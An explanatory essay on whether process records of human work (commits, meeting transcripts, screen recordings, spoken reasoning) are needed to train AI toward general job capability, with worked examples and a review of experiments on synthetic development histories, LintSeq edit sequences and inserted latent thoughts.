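# Whether records of human decisions and work can train AI toward general capability

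## What is being claimed, and what counts as process data?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained mostly on finished, published work such as books, articles, web pages and source code. Little of that material shows how people made it. Abandoned plans, arguments over what to build and reasons for choosing one design over another mostly stayed in people's heads, inboxes and meetings.

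The question is whether AI systems need records of that missing part to do skilled jobs from start to finish, or can reach the same ability another way, such as by practising on tasks that a computer can score. Here, an *artefact* is the finished output of work, such as a program or a financial model. A *process record* is any record of how an artefact or a decision came about, from saved edits to a recording of someone thinking aloud.

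### Three claims that people run together

The modest claim is that a model trained on process records does better than one trained on the artefacts alone. In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for this claim in the case of software. They regard a code repository (the folder that holds a program's files) as the end state of a long intellectual process, with the planning and debugging missing. To restore those steps, they had a language model invent a development history for each of about 300,000 public repositories. In their toy example, a model building a small calculator reasons that the main script will depend on a file of arithmetic functions, so it writes that file first, reads it back, and then writes the script. Such an ordered sequence of observations, thoughts and actions is called a *trajectory*. Nobody recorded the original programmers, though.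 If the method works, it shows that text written as a process is useful, and suggests that a model can fill in some of the missing steps by itself.

A much stronger claim is that process records are necessary, and Reed (2026) comes close to making it in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Reed argues that for most tasks, the training text contains descriptions, commentary and advice but no record of the steps by which anyone performs the task, so training on it resembles teaching a chess program from chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the exception, because there the text is the work. But Reed thinks models need practice on real problems, and he expects most of it to come from putting AI systems to work in the economy, so a system's own attempts could provide that practice. To show that *human* records are necessary, his argument would need a further premise, such as that models cannot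 start a task, or cannot tell good work from bad, until they have seen people do it.

Another claim is that process records are sufficient, so that a model trained to copy enough recorded work would become generally capable. Few people would defend this explicitly, but some assume it when they move from "process data is the missing ingredient" to "whoever collects it will have an AI worker". Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) reject it in *How to fully automate software engineering*, although their company, Mechanize, exists to supply AI developers with training material. They expect automation to begin with data from professionals and continue with trial and error, and they doubt that either one alone could have produced the leading models of 2025.

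The claims need different evidence. If training a model to copy office workers produces a mediocre agent, that is evidence against the claim that recordings are sufficient, but little evidence on whether they helped. A model that learned a whole job without recordings of people doing it would disprove the claim that recordings are necessary, at least for that job.

### How models learn, and from what

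*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage. The model reads a huge body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. The text needs no labels, so developers could use the internet more or less as they found it. The essay *How did large language models get that way* contrasts this with paying experts to check or write every example. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) notes that pretraining remains the foundation for everything later. According to *The Base Model is Dead* (Singh, 2026), though, developers have begun to change what goes into it to prepare models for the later stages.

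*Imitation learning* trains a model to take the action that a person took in the same recorded situation. For language models, it is usually called supervised fine-tuning. It uses *demonstrations*, which are trajectories recorded from people. The penalty can be the same as in pretraining, but it applies only to the person's actions. For example, if an engineer opens a file, the model should learn to open the file but doesn't need to learn to predict its contents. Demonstrations cost money because someone has to produce each one. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose (Forethought, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, 2026).

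In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model tries a task many times, and training adjusts it toward the attempts that scored well. According to Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025), developers began with pretraining, added supervised fine-tuning and RL from human feedback around 2022, and in 2025 added RL on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. In RL from human feedback, people's judgements of the answers supply the score. Karpathy observes that in the newest stage models find strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations, without a person having to write the reasoning out first.

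RL requires tasks and graders. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI, describe an *RL environment* as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. One common kind is a code repository with a bug. The model can read and edit files and run the program. Its task is to make a failing test pass, and the grader runs the tests. This setup doesn't require anyone to know how a human engineer fixed the bug. The interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task.

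Training a model on its own scored attempts has two limitations, and the case for human records depends on both. First, if every attempt fails, the scores are all alike and the model has nothing to learn from; several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 tries. Demonstrations can raise a model's success rate to that threshold, which is the role Erdil and colleagues give them. Second, some work can't be graded automatically. "There are no compilers for law," according to *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers* (Fortune, 2026), and there is no automatic test for a treatment plan, so developers must gather expert judgement about what good work looks like. But once a model does succeed, developers can save its successful trajectories and use them for imitation, so trajectories need not come from people.

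### Five levels of record

Process records differ greatly in how much they show. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice for one order, and a small team finds and fixes the cause.

The artefact is the repaired program. Its code attaches a unique number to every payment request so that the card processor can recognise a repeat and ignore it. The code may contain no record that the shop ever charged anyone twice.

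Version history is the log in which programmers save each change, called a commit, usually with a short note. It adds the order of the changes. A reader can now see that an engineer first made the shop wait longer for the processor's reply, withdrew that change two days later, and then introduced the unique number. The log shows that the first attempt failed, though perhaps not why. Over hundreds of commits, a reader can also learn a project's habits. Those habits matter to maintainers of complex projects, who routinely reject working AI-written code because it feels "alien", according to *Learning to Commit* (2026), a paper that proposes teaching coding agents from a project's past commits.

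Messages and meeting transcripts also record what other people said and the options that never became code. A support agent reports that most complaints come from phone users. One engineer proposes that the shop stop resending failed payments, but a colleague objects that shoppers on weak connections would lose their orders. The manager decides that refunds will go out before anyone changes the program.

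Screen and keystroke recordings also capture how the engineer searched for the problem. They show the engineer spending forty minutes in the wrong part of the system, opening the payment logs, sorting them by customer, turning to the page on delays in the processor's manual, and rerunning a test. They pair each small action with what the engineer was looking at, which is the form imitation learning requires.

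The screen recording showed only a cursor resting on two timestamps. With spoken or written reasoning, the engineer explains what the search meant: the two charges are always thirty seconds apart, which is how long the shop waits before resending a request, so the engineer suspects the resend.

Even all five levels together leave gaps. The engineer may have checked the timing because of a similar fault at a previous job, but not thought to mention it. This is *hidden information*, which the engineer could have stated but the record lacks. *Tacit knowledge* is harder to capture because its holder cannot fully put it into words. *Tacit knowledge and future work debate* (2019) repeats the philosopher Michael Polanyi's formula that we know more than we can tell. Oderinwale, in *Automation's appetite for human traces*, calls experts' own account of their reasons "a lossy reconstruction". A level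 also does not always include everything in the levels before it. For example, a screen recording misses a conversation in the corridor.

In *The Secret Life of Bugs* (2009), Jorge Aranda and Gina Venolia carried out something like this exercise on ten recently closed bugs at Microsoft. They reconstructed each bug's history in four stages. They started with an automatic reading of the bug database, then automatically added email and other electronic records, then had a person make sense of all of it, and finally interviewed the people involved. The total number of events they could establish across the ten bugs rose from 103 to 315, then 519, then 617.

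Three bugs, with 499 events between them, account for most of that rise. The database held 47 of those events, under a tenth, compared with 56 of the 118 events for the other seven bugs, or nearly half. A person raised the count from 315 to 519 by reading existing records, which a language model might now do. Only the last 98 events required asking anyone.

Counting events understates the loss, however, because the questions that Aranda and Venolia found hardest to answer from records began with "why". In one case, a developer committed hundreds of lines of new code shortly after someone found the bug. He had copied them from the code of his old company, which Microsoft had bought. A model that learned from the commit alone would wrongly learn that he had written them quickly. The study covers one company, and Aranda and Venolia acknowledge that open-source projects may leave fuller records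 because they communicate mostly in writing. Teams that now work through chat and recorded calls probably leave fuller records too.

### What would count as general capability

The target here is a "drop-in remote worker", which Erdil and colleagues define as an AI system that can do everything a person can do in a job performed at a computer. This excludes physical work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* uses a similar standard, AI that could automate most cognitive labour.

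An AI that can do long tasks may still be unable to do a whole job. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that by March 2026 public models could complete certain easily checked software tasks half the time, where each task would take a person between a month and several years. A job also includes work that nobody has specified and no test can check, such as finding out what a customer wants.

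It also includes learning the job. *Continual learning* is learning that goes on while a system is in use. The software engineer who blogs as ezyang (2026) imagines a model that joins a team as a new hire does, reading code, talking to people and slowly coming to understand the workplace. Such a system might need far fewer recordings in advance. But ezyang points out that people and machines alike can still gain the experience of releasing a feature to customers only by releasing one, however long that takes.

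### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought, a research organisation, separates three things that "not enough data" can mean. *Data quantity* is how many examples there are of a kind the developer already has. *Data quality* is how well those examples demonstrate the skill. *Data coverage* is whether the training data contains the skill at all. In Forethought's example of a coverage gap, a developer has plenty of finished financial models but nothing that shows the steps of building one in a spreadsheet. For the payment bug, another thousand repaired programs would add quantity, repairs by better engineers would add quality, and the first recording of how a team finds such a fault would add coverage.

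The argument for process records is mainly about coverage. The usual reply is about *sample efficiency*, meaning how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. Today's models need far more examples than people do, and better learning methods could shrink the gap. Reed answers that greater efficiency doesn't help if there is no relevant data. He also doubts that researchers could perfect continual learning inside a data centre, because they would lack a varied set of real problems to test it on. He is right that efficiency can't make up for having no data, but whether the relevant data really amounts to zero is open to dispute, since a skill with no recordings of its own may still be partly learnable from related skills, finished work, or practice.

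### Why forecasters care

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, distinguishes two ways of forecasting AI. One extends the trend in what systems can already do. The other reasons from inputs, such as how much training data exists in each field and how expensive it is to score attempts. The two forecasts can differ widely if an input is missing. For instance, the scenario *AI 2027* places a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year, but *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* objects that the data for training models on long pieces of work may not exist in time. Internet text had accumulated for decades before anyone thought of training on it, so developers could collect it almost at once. Recordings of work accumulate only as fast as people do the work and employers agree to share the recordings. If general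 capability depends on these recordings, progress depends on how fast they can be collected, which Forethought expects to take only months once learning methods are efficient enough. If models can learn the same skills through practice, progress depends instead on computing power and on how quickly people can build tasks with graders they trust.

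## Why might finished work not be enough?

The case for needing recordings has three premises: finished work leaves out the steps that produced it, many different sequences of steps could have led to the same work, and doing a job means producing the steps. If all three are true, a model could become very good at predicting finished work and still be unable to do the job.

### Writing about work and doing it

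As evidence that the steps are missing, Reed writes that "There is no Github for closing a Series B." GitHub is the site where programmers publish their code, and a Series B is a round of investment in a young company. Founders can read advice about raising money, but the phone calls, spreadsheet revisions and rejected offers behind a deal are not online. Reed guesses that teaching models to program would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour if the internet had never existed, and he thinks developers now face the same problem with most other tasks.

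Reed illustrates the gap with Dominion, a card game with plenty of published strategy advice. In his experience, Claude writes compellingly about the game but isn't great at playing it. He blames training that rewards advice that looks good over strategies that win, though this is one person's impression of one game. Reed has the same trouble. Before a session of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes around twelve hours, he spends weeks reading strategy threads and planning his turns, then finds about five minutes in that his plan has nothing to do with the game in front of him. The story supports his view that reading about a task is a poor substitute for doing it, but it isn't evidence that recordings of other people's games would have helped him more than playing a few extra games himself.

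Reed exempts programming, where the text is the work, but he concedes in a footnote that the exemption is imperfect. He says this is why companies can't yet hire even superb coding agents outright as engineers. Programming is therefore the hardest test for the argument. If even a program leaves out most of what its programmers knew, other finished work presumably leaves out more.

### What one changed line leaves out

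Suppose a clinic's booking software texts patients a reminder 24 hours before each appointment. A programmer changes the 24 to 48, with the note "send reminders earlier". The repository now holds the old number, the new number, the date, the programmer's name and the note. It does not show:

- that a receptionist asked for the change, because patients tend to cancel when the reminder arrives and one day is too short to find somebody else for the slot;
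- that the programmer went through three months of cancellations and found that the clinic usually needs about two days to refill a slot;
- that the team thought about sending two reminders and dropped the idea because each text costs money;
- that the programmer checked what happens to patients who book less than 48 hours ahead, found that the software already handled them, and left that part alone;
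- that the clinic's manager had to agree;
- whether the change worked.

Typing the change takes a few seconds, and nearly everything an employer would pay for is in the list. The check on late bookings is especially hard to recover from the finished program because it found no problem and so changed nothing.

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up, which he called a theory, and that the program and its documents are secondary. He took the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur thought a programmer's theory goes beyond the documents in at least three ways: the programmer knows which part of the program matches which part of the world, why each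 part is the way it is, and how to change the program to meet a new demand.

Anyone who reads the clinic's code can see that the program waits until 48 hours before the appointment. The programmer also knows why: 48 hours is how long the clinic needs to refill a slot. When a physiotherapist with a long waiting list asks for the same change, the programmer will ask how fast slots refill there, while somebody who has only the code may well use 48 again.

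Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. One group had written a compiler that worked very well, and a second group set out to extend it for a slightly larger programming language on a different machine. The second group had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without that advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but many additions had made it useless.

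This is weaker evidence of missing information than it first appears. According to Naur, the documentation discussed at length the facilities that the newcomers overlooked, so capable, motivated people had the information and failed to use it. Perhaps, as Naur believed, reading can't produce the understanding they needed. Or perhaps there was too much to read, in which case a model that can take in all the documentation at once might do better.

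Naur's view would also count against recording the process. He held that a theory could not be put into words at all (the problem of tacit knowledge), so a meeting transcript could not capture it any more than a program could. He advised training newcomers by having them do the work alongside people who already understand it, which seems closer to practice with feedback than to reading a log.

### Many histories, one result

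A second difficulty would remain even if everything could be put into words. Naur observed that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways, all of them correct judging only by what the program does. Many different histories can also end in the same change. Barn and Clark, discussing Naur's paper, make the related point that one program may have several theories.

Probability theory has a compact way to write this down:

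p(x) = Σ p(z) p(x|z)

Here x is the artefact, in this case the changed line. Each z is one complete process that could have led to it, including everything people noticed, considered and did. The term p(z) is the probability that people go through that process, and p(x|z) is the probability that they end up with this artefact if they do. Multiplying the two gives the probability that this process happened and produced this line. The sign Σ means adding up these products for every possible process, which gives p(x), the total probability of the artefact. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, start from the same product. They regard web text as the compressed result of a much wordier thought process, and z as the part the writer left out.

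Pretraining scores a model only on p(x), the probability it gives to the whole text, and not on the hidden process behind that text. The penalties for each word add up to the negative logarithm of p(x). The invented numbers below show what can go wrong when programmers arrive at a reminder time in one of three ways. They compare the true probabilities with those of a mistaken model.

| Hidden process (z) | Truth: p(z) × p(x given z) | Mistaken model: p(z) × p(x given z) |
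|---|---|---|
| Study the clinic's cancellations | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 |
| Copy the setting from another clinic | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Guess a number | 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Total, p(x) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both columns add up to one half, so a model with the true probabilities and the mistaken model would receive the same penalty on this line, about 0.7. But they give very different probabilities for how the line came about. The probability of a process given the artefact is its product divided by the total. The true probabilities give a 48 per cent chance that the programmer studied the cancellations, while the mistaken model gives no chance of that and a 90 per cent chance that the programmer copied another clinic.

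If both models were given the job at a clinic that has nobody to copy, one would sometimes look at the cancellations, while the other would guess. A single recording of a programmer studying cancellations would have distinguished them, because the mistaken model gave that process a probability of zero, which carries an infinite penalty. Real language models don't contain a table of processes, but their pretraining penalty is also calculated from the total.

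### Producing the steps

A model can often write a short program directly, without going through the process a person would. But most of a job takes place in situations that no finished product contains, such as a half-changed program, a test that fails for no obvious reason, or a customer who hasn't answered. A worker has to do something sensible in each of them.

Even when the product is pure text, people rarely write it in the order a model reads it. Many programs begin with a list of the outside libraries they use, which the programmer adds to as the need arises. A model that reads from the top has to predict the list before it has seen any of the code that needs it. It is learning to predict the finished program, which is a different skill from working out how to write one.

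If z is what's missing, the obvious remedy is to record it. In the No Priors podcast episode *The Road to Autonomous Intelligence with Andrej Karpathy* (2024), Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reportedly described the ideal training data as people's thoughts while they solve problems. Nobody can record thoughts directly, so the practical alternative is to record what people do. People were already suggesting this when Microsoft was adding Copilot, its AI assistant, to its office programs. A company that makes the operating system, the browser, the email program and the word processor could log everything in an office task except the worker's thoughts. Technical support would be a convenient place to start. The log would hold the support agent's actions and messages, and the developer could use the customer's answer to "did this solve your problem?" to identify which logs were worth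 copying.

Mechanize's roadmap is the most explicit plan for using such data. It uses professionals' data first and reinforcement learning second. The human data is meant to give the model its first successes, and practice then lets a developer turn computing power directly into better performance. Erdil and colleagues want this practice to happen in simulated workplaces much richer than those of 2025. They compare training in the 2025 simulations to learning software engineering without internet access and without being able to work with more than two people at once. Eventually the model would learn well enough to go into real workplaces and improve from its own successes and failures there.

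Andrej Karpathy thinks developers needed language models before they could build agents that operate web pages. In the podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Dwarkesh Patel about his work on Universe, an early OpenAI project. His agent was supposed to learn from rewards to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It mashed keys and clicked around, and rewards came so rarely that it could not learn. Developers now build such agents on top of a language model.

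Reinforcement learning does need a starting point, but the one Karpathy describes came from pretraining on internet text, most of it finished work. For operating web pages, at least, this pretraining made models capable enough to start learning from practice. The roadmap depends on the further claim that in harder jobs a pretrained model would fail nearly every time until it had been trained on records of professionals at work. This is plausible for some jobs, but it has to be shown for each one, and it becomes less likely as pretrained models improve.

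The roadmap may also give human data too small a role. Erdil and colleagues admit that it is hard to grade whether an agent follows the vague wishes of a customer who has no specification, whether its code will be easy to maintain, or whether it avoids decisions that are hard to reverse later. If nobody can grade these skills, practice can't improve them much beyond the level the model learned from human data. Recordings would then have to teach the model more than a starting level of skill in those parts of the job.

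### The reply: predicting the product means inferring the process

Many AI researchers think this argument underrates prediction. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known version of this objection in a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang the day after the release of GPT-4, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). His example was a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to reveal the criminal's name, and the model has to predict it. To do this well, the model has to have followed the clues, because knowing which words tend to follow which others won't help it much. Sutskever concluded that a network trained to predict text accurately learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

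He also had experimental evidence. Before the first GPT model, OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, without labelling which reviews were favourable. Once it predicted well enough, the researchers found a single unit inside it that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. The network had learned to track a hidden cause of the text, the reviewer's opinion, because that opinion helps predict the next character. This is an easy case, since a reviewer's opinion affects nearly every sentence, while an option that a team rejected may not affect a single character of the final program.

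The reply also applies to the mistaken model in the table. That model matched the truth on one line from one clinic, but pretraining covers an enormous number of texts. If programmers study cancellations, reminder times across thousands of clinics will rise and fall with how long each clinic takes to refill a slot. If they mostly copy, the same few numbers will recur. A model with the wrong idea of how programmers work would predict the wrong pattern and have a higher loss. In general, different processes produce different patterns somewhere in the data, so training a model to predict all of it favors getting the process right.

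Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. His first example is a web page that lists numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. Whoever wrote the page could pick two primes and multiply them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to find the primes, which is extremely hard for large numbers. More ordinary text may have taken somebody hours or days to write, while GPT-4 had to predict each word in as many steps of computation as it has layers, perhaps a couple of hundred. To predict a person's next word as well as possible, the model has to work out what the person was thinking.

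This shows that the training goal keeps rewarding a better grasp of the process, even past human level, but not that a given model will attain that grasp. Readers commenting on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that knowing what a perfect predictor would do tells you little about what a particular system of limited size will do. Yudkowsky's own example supports their objection, since he says GPT won't manage it for primes of any significant size. One reader added that by 2024 the question had stopped mattering in practice, because developers no longer trained models on human text alone.

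Karpathy, speaking to Patel, took a position between the two sides. He thinks that pretraining gives a model a large store of knowledge and, separately, makes it intelligent, because the internet is full of problem-solving patterns for it to absorb. But he found the agents of that time poor at anything far from what the internet covers, and suspected that they relied too heavily on what they had memorised.

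### Where the inference should work

Sutskever's detective novel is an unusually favorable example because a mystery writer includes clues to give readers a chance of solving it. People don't write code changes to help strangers deduce what happened in the meeting beforehand. Even with the novel, a model that names the murderer has reconstructed the detective's reasoning, not the novelist's. The novelist may have chosen the murderer first and added the clues later, perhaps after abandoning other plots, but predicting the name requires none of that history. Reading mysteries might therefore teach a model to solve them without teaching it how to plan one.

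The inference should work best when the beginning and end leave few possibilities for the middle. Ruan and colleagues give the example of a school problem in which two consecutive square numbers differ by 35 and the student must find the larger one, 324. There are only a few sensible routes from that question to that answer. The squares of n and n + 1 differ by 2n + 1, so n is 17, and 18 squared is 324. A reader can check each step. This helps explain why mathematics is where researchers have had some success in restoring missing steps. Ruan and colleagues raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 5.7 to 25.4 per cent by adding machine-written thoughts to its training text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) later found that inserted thoughts also improved a model's predictions more than rewording the documents did.

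A model can fail to infer what it needs from finished work even when the work contains enough information. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them takes too much computation. In such cases, a more capable model might succeed where a weaker one fails.

With the clinic's reminder, more computation would not be enough. If studying, copying and guessing were all equally likely to produce a 48, seeing the 48 would not change the odds, and the model could rely only on how common it believed each one to be. It would probably still produce a sensible explanation. In Ruan and colleagues' method, the model writes several candidate thoughts for a passage and favours those that are plausible in themselves and make the passage likely. The method cannot compare these thoughts with what the writer was actually thinking, because the writer didn't record it. Other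 documents, such as an email about empty slots, may settle the question, but only if they are in the training data.

The reasoning behind a decision is even harder to reconstruct when the work produces no artefact. If a team decides against building a feature, or a firm turns down a client, there may be no finished product from which to infer why. Training data drawn from finished work therefore includes few of the projects that people were right to abandon.

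How much this matters depends on whether the model needs the original process or only one that works. An employer doesn't care whether an AI system thinks about reminders as the first programmer did. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to recover a program's theory from its documents alone, but allowed that an attempt might produce a different theory at considerable cost. A different theory would be fine if it held up when the clinic's needs changed. The danger is that the model learns a process that fits every old artefact but fails on a new case. Trying the process on new cases can reveal this if somebody measures the result. The clinic, for example, will know within weeks whether its slots are filling. But when it takes ten years to find out whether a decision was right, a record of why people made it may be the best evidence available.

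## Does training on the process beat training on the product?

To find out whether steps help, researchers train two copies of a model, one on finished work and the other on the same work with steps leading up to it. Ideally, both copies have the same training budget and take the same tests. Several groups have run experiments of roughly this kind since 2024, mostly on programs and mathematical text. The copy trained with steps usually does better, though often by only a few points. But in most of these experiments, software made up the steps afterwards from the finished work, so they don't record what anyone did.

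### Inventing histories for 300,000 programs

Zeng and colleagues, at ByteDance Seed, Fudan University and several other institutions, ran the most direct test on whole programs. They gave each of their roughly 300,000 repositories to a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen first wrote the part of a planner. It read the whole repository, wrote a brief like one a client might send, and decided which files to create and in what order. Then, for each file, it wrote the part of a programmer who thinks about what the file has to do, opens the other files it depends on, and writes the code. Qwen made up the whole exchange with the finished code already in hand, and none of the code was run.

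A made-up history can stop matching the program it is supposed to explain, so the researchers gave Qwen the program's real folder layout, a map of which files use which, and an outline of the functions in each file. The imaginary programmer's thoughts are still invented, but wherever the programmer opens or writes a file, the researchers replaced Qwen's version with the file's real contents.

Next, the researchers searched for better thoughts. A model wrote two alternatives to each thought, and they measured how well a language model could predict the real code after reading each version. They used perplexity, which is e raised to the average pretraining penalty. A model that gives every correct next word fragment a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. If an alternative lowered the perplexity, it replaced the original thought. They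 did this for three rounds.

In the notation of the clinic example, the search looks for the z that maximizes p(x|z). It ignores p(z), the probability that anybody would have that thought, so a thought that recited the code would score very well. The instructions tell the model to reason as if it had never seen the finished code, but the code is in the prompt, and details from it end up in the thoughts. In one published example, a web page that displays records from a database, the original thought planned only to show the results "in the required format". After two rounds, the thought included the exact template that the real code uses for each row, which a programmer would rarely have in mind at that stage unless the client had asked for it.

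The histories came to about 4 billion tokens (words or word fragments). To test them, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on another 20 billion tokens. General material made up 70 per cent of that text and a fixed set of other repositories made up 18 per cent, both the same in every version. The remaining 12 per cent was finished code, invented steps or refined steps, depending on the version. As in imitation learning, the model was not penalised for wrongly predicting the contents of files that the imaginary programmer opened.

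When the token budget is fixed, refined histories have the disadvantage of covering only about 40 per cent as many programs as plain code, counting repeats. The average repository takes about 12,100 tokens as a refined history and 4,900 as plain code.

| Test | Finished code | Invented steps | Refined steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts in long text (Ruler), at 16,000 / 32,000 / 64,000 tokens | 86.9 / 83.2 / 61.0 | 87.5 / 84.0 / 58.1 | 87.1 / 84.4 / 61.8 |
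| Varied long-text tasks (Helmet), same lengths | 60.4 / 61.0 / 57.1 | 61.6 / 62.0 / 57.3 | 62.0 / 62.7 / 57.8 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 34.8 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| Tasks on long code (LongCodeBench), at 32,000 / 64,000 tokens | 34.2 / 27.4 | 34.5 / 31.1 | 36.5 / 30.3 |
| Exam questions (AGI-Eval) | 35.8 | 36.3 | 36.9 |
| Mixed reasoning problems (BBH) | 66.3 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| School word problems (GSM-8k) | 61.9 | 61.9 | 61.0 |
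| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Skills that software and research agents need (APTBench) | 29.0 | 30.1 | 29.7 |

Refined steps beat finished code on 13 of the 14 scores, counting each length separately. That looks like more than luck, although Zeng and colleagues report no repeat runs, and one lucky training run could lift several scores at once. The margins are small; the largest lead over finished code in the table is 3.7 points. On HumanEval, the model trained on refined steps solved 61 of the 164 exercises, and the one trained on finished code solved 57. A reference model trained on an existing data mixture called Prolong solved 27, so on that test the extra code mattered far more than its invented history.

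Finished code did as well as or better than the steps on several benchmarks. On school word problems, it tied with the invented steps and beat the refined ones. It also beat the invented steps on mixed reasoning and on the longest version of Ruler. Prolong, the reference mixture, beat all three versions on the longest Helmet tasks and, very slightly, on the exam questions. Zeng and colleagues list MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, among their benchmarks but give no score for it.

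The agent test is the most relevant to doing a job, and its results are mixed. In the bug-fixing tasks, invented steps raised the planning score from 37.0 to 40.7. Refined steps scored 38.7 for planning, but only 25.4 for writing the actual fix, compared with 26.7 for finished code. For open-ended planning in the research tasks, finished code scored 16.1, invented steps 13.4 and refined steps 10.4, although one would expect written-out plans to help there. One possible reason is that the search favours thoughts that lead to one known answer, which an open-ended plan doesn't have.

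These histories are also much tidier than real ones. The imaginary programmers can read and write files but cannot run them, and every file comes out right the first time, so there are no failed tests or abandoned designs. Such a history of the payment bug would leave out the withdrawn change that made the shop wait longer for a reply, just as the finished program does. The experiment therefore tests whether it helps to see a program put together in a sensible order with an explanation at each step.

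It also has a confounder. Qwen3-30B-A3B is newer and more capable than Llama-3-8B, so its explanations contain programming knowledge that Llama may have lacked. Llama might have gained just as much if Qwen had written ordinary documentation for the same code, but Zeng and colleagues did not test this.

### Steps that need no stronger model

Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024), in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, avoided the problem by generating steps without a language model. Their method, LintSeq, takes a finished program and deletes one line at random. A linter, a tool that checks code for errors without running it, then finds any lines that no longer make sense. If the deleted line loaded a list of appointments, for example, LintSeq also deletes the lines that go through the list. It repeats this process until no code is left. In reverse order,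 the deletions become a series of insertions that builds the program from an empty file without introducing new errors at any step.

They applied this to about 88,900 programs, each paired with an instruction, and fine-tuned pairs of models for the same number of training steps. One model in each pair learned to write the program in one go and the other learned to write it edit by edit. Across four models with 2.6 to 14 billion parameters, the edit-by-edit versions scored an average of 2.3 points higher on HumanEval and between 1.1 and 4.3 points higher on three other programming tests. The edit-by-edit versions of two tiny models that the researchers pretrained themselves also did better on HumanEval, scoring 12.8 per cent against 9.1 with 150 million parameters and 13.4 against 11.3 with 400 million. The advantage grew when models could make many attempts at each problem, because the edit-by-edit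 models' attempts were more varied.

The order of the edits matters. When Piterbarg and colleagues deleted lines at random without consulting the linter, the tiny models did clearly worse than with LintSeq. The larger one's HumanEval score dropped from 8.4 to 6.0 per cent under that comparison's sampling settings.

LintSeq generates its edits from finished code, the linter's rules for the language, and a random number generator, so they contain no information about how anybody wrote the program. Yet the average gain on HumanEval is about the same as the one Zeng and colleagues got from refined histories. The models and training differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that some of the benefit of "process" data comes from breaking the work into smaller pieces in a workable order, which a company can do without recording its programmers.

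LintSeq's edits only insert code, so a model trained on them alone never learns to delete code. Piterbarg and colleagues suggest mixing in real edits from people or following up with reinforcement learning.

### Thoughts behind ordinary text

Ruan and colleagues controlled better for the influence of a stronger model. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages, within a total budget of 8 billion tokens, and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write the missing thoughts. For comparison, they had it rephrase the same pages, once in ordinary styles and once with detailed reasoning added.

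| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Fresh pages from the same source, no repeats | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Rephrased pages | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Pages rephrased with reasoning | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Original pages with thoughts inserted | 25.4 | 33.6 |

Plain rephrasing nearly doubled the MATH score, about the same gain as the model got from billions of tokens of fresh human text. So some of the improvement comes just from having a capable model rewrite the material. Adding reasoning raised the score another eight points, and placing that reasoning beside the passages it explains raised it six more.

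In a further variant, the researchers mixed the thoughts with unrelated passages. The model still scored 22.4 on MATH, but only 20.2 on GSM8K. For competition mathematics, then, most of the benefit came from training on a lot of worked reasoning, whether or not it explained the text beside it.

They also tried to do without the stronger model. They used GPT-4o-mini's thoughts only for a small starter set, and after that the 1.1-billion-parameter model wrote its own thoughts for a new set of pages. A fresh copy trained on the result and wrote better thoughts, and the process repeated. MATH scores rose for three rounds, and the models beat others trained on the plain text, given either equal computing or equal passes over the pages. This is the best evidence here that the gain doesn't come only from a stronger model's knowledge, although the starter set did supply some. When the researchers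 prompted the models with a few worked examples, GSM8K scores fell from round to round but stayed above those of the models trained on plain text. The decline disappeared after fine-tuning on that kind of problem.

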